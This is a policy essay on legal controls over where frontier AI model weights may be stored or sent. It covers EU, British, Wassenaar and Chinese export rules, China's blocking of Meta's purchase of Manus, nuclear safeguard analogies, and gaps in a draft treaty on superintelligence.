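American export law now generally does not cover a model that a French company trains and keeps in France. That leaves France or the European Union to control it, and their control could end at the border.

If Norway alone required a permit to send weights abroad, it could have stopped the Abu Dhabi company that trained its model there from moving the weights to Singapore, where it now keeps them. Once the weights were in Singapore, the company could send copies to a customer in Brazil without Norway's permission. If Singapore had the same rule, the company would need a second permit, but the Brazilian customer could still pass the weights on. Brazil could close that route with its own delivery test, or with a storage test requiring anyone who holds such weights to show that they received them lawfully. Each additional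 country with such rules closes some routes, but a company could still avoid them by using a single place without them that has enough chips to run the model.

### The European list

The European Union (2021) controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, through Regulation 2021/821. Under the definition that EU Monitor reprints, an export includes sending software or technology by email, telephone or "any other electronic means" to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, or making it available electronically to people outside that territory. A developer in Paris that gave a customer in Jakarta a download link to controlled software would arguably have exported the software before the customer downloaded it.

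The EU's "making available" wording is a delivery test. The more natural reading is that the customer must be able to obtain the software or technology itself. A regulator might still try to stretch the wording to cover a customer who merely queries a model in Paris, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The EU left open how to treat a company that stores its own files on a foreign cloud. The regulation's preamble suggests broad licences or agreed interpretations for such transfers, whereas the United States exempts files with strong enough end-to-end encryption.

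These definitions matter for weights mainly if weights are on the EU's control list, Annex I. The European Commission updated that list in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), and the updated list has no entry for weights. The additions included quantum technologies, semiconductors and advanced computing, according to Agence Europe's *EU updates its list of dual-use items subject to export controls* (2025). AEB's *Check your material master*, a page from a customs software company, reports another update published on 19 November 2026, which a developer would also have to check.

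The list also includes software specially designed to generate or deliver programs that break into computers, and this more general entry could still cover an unusual model. A general model that is good at hacking was not specially designed for it, but a company that fine-tuned a model only for hacking would have a weaker argument that the entry does not apply. The regulation's definitions also make it harder to cover model weights. It defines software as programs, meaning instructions for a computer, and technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use goods. A file of several billion numbers does not fit either definition well.

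European governments can also require a licence for unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *The new EU dual-use regulation enters into force* describes another power, which lets a member state control items missing from Annex I. Most dual-use items move freely within the EU, so if France put closed weights on a national list, a developer could try moving them to the Netherlands and exporting them from there. The regulation lets the Dutch authorities require a licence on the basis of the French list. Several EU states can therefore already apply one country's delivery test, but each government has to choose to do so.

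The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating custody. It applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they trained them, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must adequately protect such a model and its physical infrastructure against cybersecurity threats. A Californian company that sells access in Germany can therefore have a duty under EU law to protect weights that have never left California. The Act does not specify which country the company must keep the weights in or restrict where it may send them.

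### Britain and the Wassenaar Arrangement

British export law also covers electronic transfers of listed software and technology. According to Global Sanctions' *Export controls*, such rules usually mean that a download from abroad can be an export, as can carrying a controlled file on a laptop. Britain added its own controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technology in 2024, but it has no listed category for model weights. A London developer can generally send closed weights abroad without an export licence unless sanctions or the controls on weapons and military uses apply.

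Britain and nearly all EU countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of arms and dual-use items to control. Each member decides for itself whether to license an export. The lists have no entry for weights, so the American control of January 2025 went beyond what the other members had agreed to. China, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

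Members add items by consensus, and Russia is a member. The European Commission (2025) blames Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine for difficulties in reaching agreement. EU countries got around this by all accepting commitments to control additional items. They told the Commission in May 2025, and it added the items to the EU list. University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* confirms that the update included items on which the export-control groups could not agree unanimously.

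Willing governments could add closed weights in the same way. They would have to agree on which models to cover, and a threshold of 10^26 operations might cover American companies' models and hardly any European ones. They would also have to treat one another as safe destinations. Poland had good reason to object to the Diffusion Rule, but it might accept a control that let weights move freely among members. Even if the group included the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea, a developer could still train a model in the Gulf and store its weights in Malaysia.

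### China and the sale of Manus

China's controls depend more on where a technology came from and who developed it. The Commerce Ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 the ministry added some technology for speaking to AI systems, as well as personalised recommendation technology, which complicated a sale of TikTok. To export a technology that needs a licence, a company must get approval before substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, then obtain the licence after signing the contract. The catalogue has no general category for model weights, though a model could embody a listed technology. Under China's Export Control Law, a Chinese citizen or company also exports a controlled item by providing it to a foreigner.

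China's best-known intervention over AI that had moved abroad concerned Manus, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks. *What is China really blocking with the Manus deal ban?* (2026), from the Chinese state news service ECNS, gives the official account. A Chinese start-up, Butterfly Effect, launched Manus in March 2025. By June the start-up had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for about $2 billion.

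China's Commerce Ministry opened a review of Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026. The Independent's *China to probe Meta's acquisition of artificial intelligence startup Manus* quotes Cui Fan, a Beijing professor who thought a key question was whether anyone had exported restricted technology without a licence. Verdict's *China reviews Meta-Manus deal over technology transfer concerns* cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking this about both Manus's move to Singapore and its later sale to Meta. The Financial Times's sources did not expect decisive intervention because they did not consider Manus core technology.

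On 27 April 2026, China told the parties to cancel Meta's acquisition of Manus (Lim, 2026, *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta*). The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. China therefore blocked the sale as a foreign investment, without publicly establishing that anyone had exported a technology in the catalogue.

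That description doesn't obviously fit an American company buying a Singaporean one, but ECNS explains it by the principle of "substance over form". Chinese engineers had done most of the early research in China, and the company's core business was still there when it moved its headquarters. It then gradually transferred staff and technology abroad. A lawyer quoted in the article argues that these transfers and the sale to Meta should be considered together, so the review could cover the sale even though it took place after the company had left China.

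On this reasoning, China had authority because Manus was developed there, much as under a training test, but that authority covered people and a business rather than a particular file. Manus would also have been a poor test of control over weights because, according to its founders, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

China could enforce the order because the people and companies involved still had ties to the country. Global Times' *China conducts reviews of foreign investment in accordance with laws and regulations* (2026) records a press briefing question about reports that two Manus executives could not leave China. The Foreign Ministry spokesman referred questions about the case to other authorities. Meta also earns a lot from Chinese advertisers. A government could not count on having the same leverage if foreign owners and staff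 held the weights.

Singapore did not contest China's order blocking the Meta-Manus deal. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports a minister's view that the home country's government decides whether a technology company may relocate to Singapore. A host country that takes this position gives up much of the authority a storage test would give it.

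Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June, according to Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus said it would operate independently again (Zhang (2026), in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). China's order restored the company's ownership, but it could not undo what Meta's engineers had learned, and it would be hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy of the code. China has since focused on stopping such moves earlier. Cheng (2026), in *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*, describes stricter oversight of Chinese investment abroad from 1 July.

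### How nuclear conditions follow the material

In the nuclear trade, governments have more experience of controlling what exported equipment produces. In 1965 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a system of safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, for particular nuclear supplies. It later extended the system, known by its document number, INFCIRC/66. Most countries without nuclear weapons have since accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, but India, Israel and Pakistan still have the older type of agreement.

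Suppose Canada supplies a reactor under such an agreement, and the buyer loads it with uranium from its own mines. The reactor turns some of that uranium into plutonium, which comes under safeguards because a safeguarded reactor produced it. If the buyer then uses the plutonium as fuel in a second reactor that it built itself, any new plutonium made from that fuel comes under safeguards too. Section 734.9(l) worked in a similar way, with chips in place of the reactor and weights in place of the plutonium.

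The United States adds its own conditions in nuclear cooperation agreements, and Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act has generally required them in new agreements since 1978. The buyer needs American consent to transfer material covered by the agreement to another country, which is a delivery test. It also needs consent to reprocess the material, which is how plutonium is separated from used fuel. Under a storage test, it may keep plutonium and highly enriched uranium only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance. The United States can also demand its supplies back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device.

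When a reactor uses nuclear material from several countries, accountants apply each supplier's conditions to a proportional share of the plutonium produced. If a quarter of the uranium is subject to American conditions, so is a quarter of the plutonium, or 25 kilograms out of 100. If the United States supplied the reactor itself, its conditions can apply to all of the plutonium. BIS chose the stricter approach for model weights, since section 734.9(l) set no minimum share of training on controlled chips.

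Export conditions have failed before when no one inspected compliance. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the IAEA did not inspect it, and India called the test a peaceful explosion. Several supplier countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their conditions, so that a buyer could not turn to a less strict seller.

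### Why the accounts would not show a missing copy

Nuclear inspectors can check a promise because material that leaves one place is missing from it. For a given period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30, it should have 110. If inspectors measure 109.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Some of that may be measurement error. Inspectors compare the shortfall with the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb.

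The same calculation cannot detect copied weights. If an employee secretly copies a model, the company still has its original at the end of the year, so the amount unaccounted for is zero however many copies the employee has sent out. Inspectors would have to watch every act of copying instead of measuring what remains, and do so continuously, because someone could send the file in half an hour.

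Returning the supplies would not work either, because a company that returns a drive of weights may have kept a copy, whereas a country that returns its plutonium no longer has it. Nuclear safeguards can also end when material has been used up or diluted until nobody can practicably recover it, but running a model does not use up its weights.

Nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem with know-how, which a buyer can also copy without returning to the seller. Some agreements of the 1970s, including the one for France's planned sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, presumed that any plant of the same type the buyer built within 20 years was a copy and placed it under safeguards. Inspectors then did not have to prove where the engineers had got their ideas. The presumption could work because few countries were building such plants. Many companies train language models with similar architectures,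 so a presumption that each one copied an earlier model would mostly catch independent work.

The nuclear conditions also depend on the consent of the buyer's government, which accepts inspections in an agreement, usually because it wants the reactor and its fuel. Under 734.9(l), BIS claimed authority over weights in Malaysia without such an agreement. A group of states could obtain consent by making inspections a condition of buying advanced chips, but access to the data centre would not show inspectors how many copies of the weights had left it.

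### Draft treaties on AI

The most detailed draft treaty on advanced AI would control chips, training and research, but has no article on where a developer may store a finished model's weights or to whom it may send them. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring.

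| Activity | Requirement | How others might detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, repeating declared work |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Advance report of code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Inspectors on site and requests for copies of the model |
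| Keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Declared, monitored site, with the chip register updated every 90 days | Sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval | Inspectors may observe the transfer |
| Copying or moving a finished model's weights | No specific requirement | No specific procedure |

Parts of the draft cover custody. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and countries get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. However, the Technical Body can ask for copies of a model during and after monitored training. It would then hold weights from many developers, which would make it an attractive target, yet the draft requires only that it "maintain robust security practices". Scher and colleagues also suggest early steps before a full treaty, including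 annual confidential disclosures about important AI systems that would not include the weights.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal, also starts from computing power. It applies principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to a moratorium on dangerous AI development. No published draft treaty appears to develop a storage test for weights in detail.

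Scher and colleagues have good reasons for starting with chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced processors in them. Inspectors can seal, photograph and count chips as they do nuclear material, for which the IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Stopping dangerous training also leaves no dangerous model file to guard. If such a model already existed, Scher and colleagues say, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as training.

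Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained above their limit of 10^24 operations by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those with published weights, and propose to limit only large amounts of further training. They also estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years without restrictions on research, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. The draft therefore restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

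The chip limits would also miss some stolen models. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would not fit, so a thief would need a larger cluster, which its owner would have to declare. But if the thief quantized the model to 4 bits, it would fit on a server with eight H100s, half the limit. The thief could also train it further with up to 10^22 operations, about a week's work for 16 H100s, without reporting anything. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes far fewer operations.

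### What a shared storage test would need

A treaty could add a storage test by listing the sites that may hold the weights of frontier models and requiring permission for each transfer between them. Developers would log data leaving those sites, and inspectors would audit the logs. Inspectors would catch careless companies more easily than they would catch a government hiding a copy, since that government could also control the logs.

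Inspectors might have more success looking for copies in use. At each monitored data centre, they could run every model file through a one-way hash function and compare the result with a register of hashes of permitted models. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so to recognise a fine-tuned or quantized copy they would also need to compare the weights or the model's answers. Developers would resist giving foreign inspectors that much access. A distilled model might still escape detection, because it has its own weights.

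States that host most of the world's advanced chips could use such checks to keep unlicensed weights out of large commercial services. The group would need only enough members that a company outside it would struggle to find computing power. This kind of storage test depends on the chip controls, because inspectors would look in monitored data centres. It would do little about a copy on a single server that nobody has to declare.

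Scher and colleagues mention another proposal, a joint global project to develop AI. If governments allowed only that project to train frontier models, it could keep the weights at a few jointly guarded sites. Governments would then have far fewer places to inspect, but they would have to agree on who could use the models and trust one another's staff not to copy the weights.
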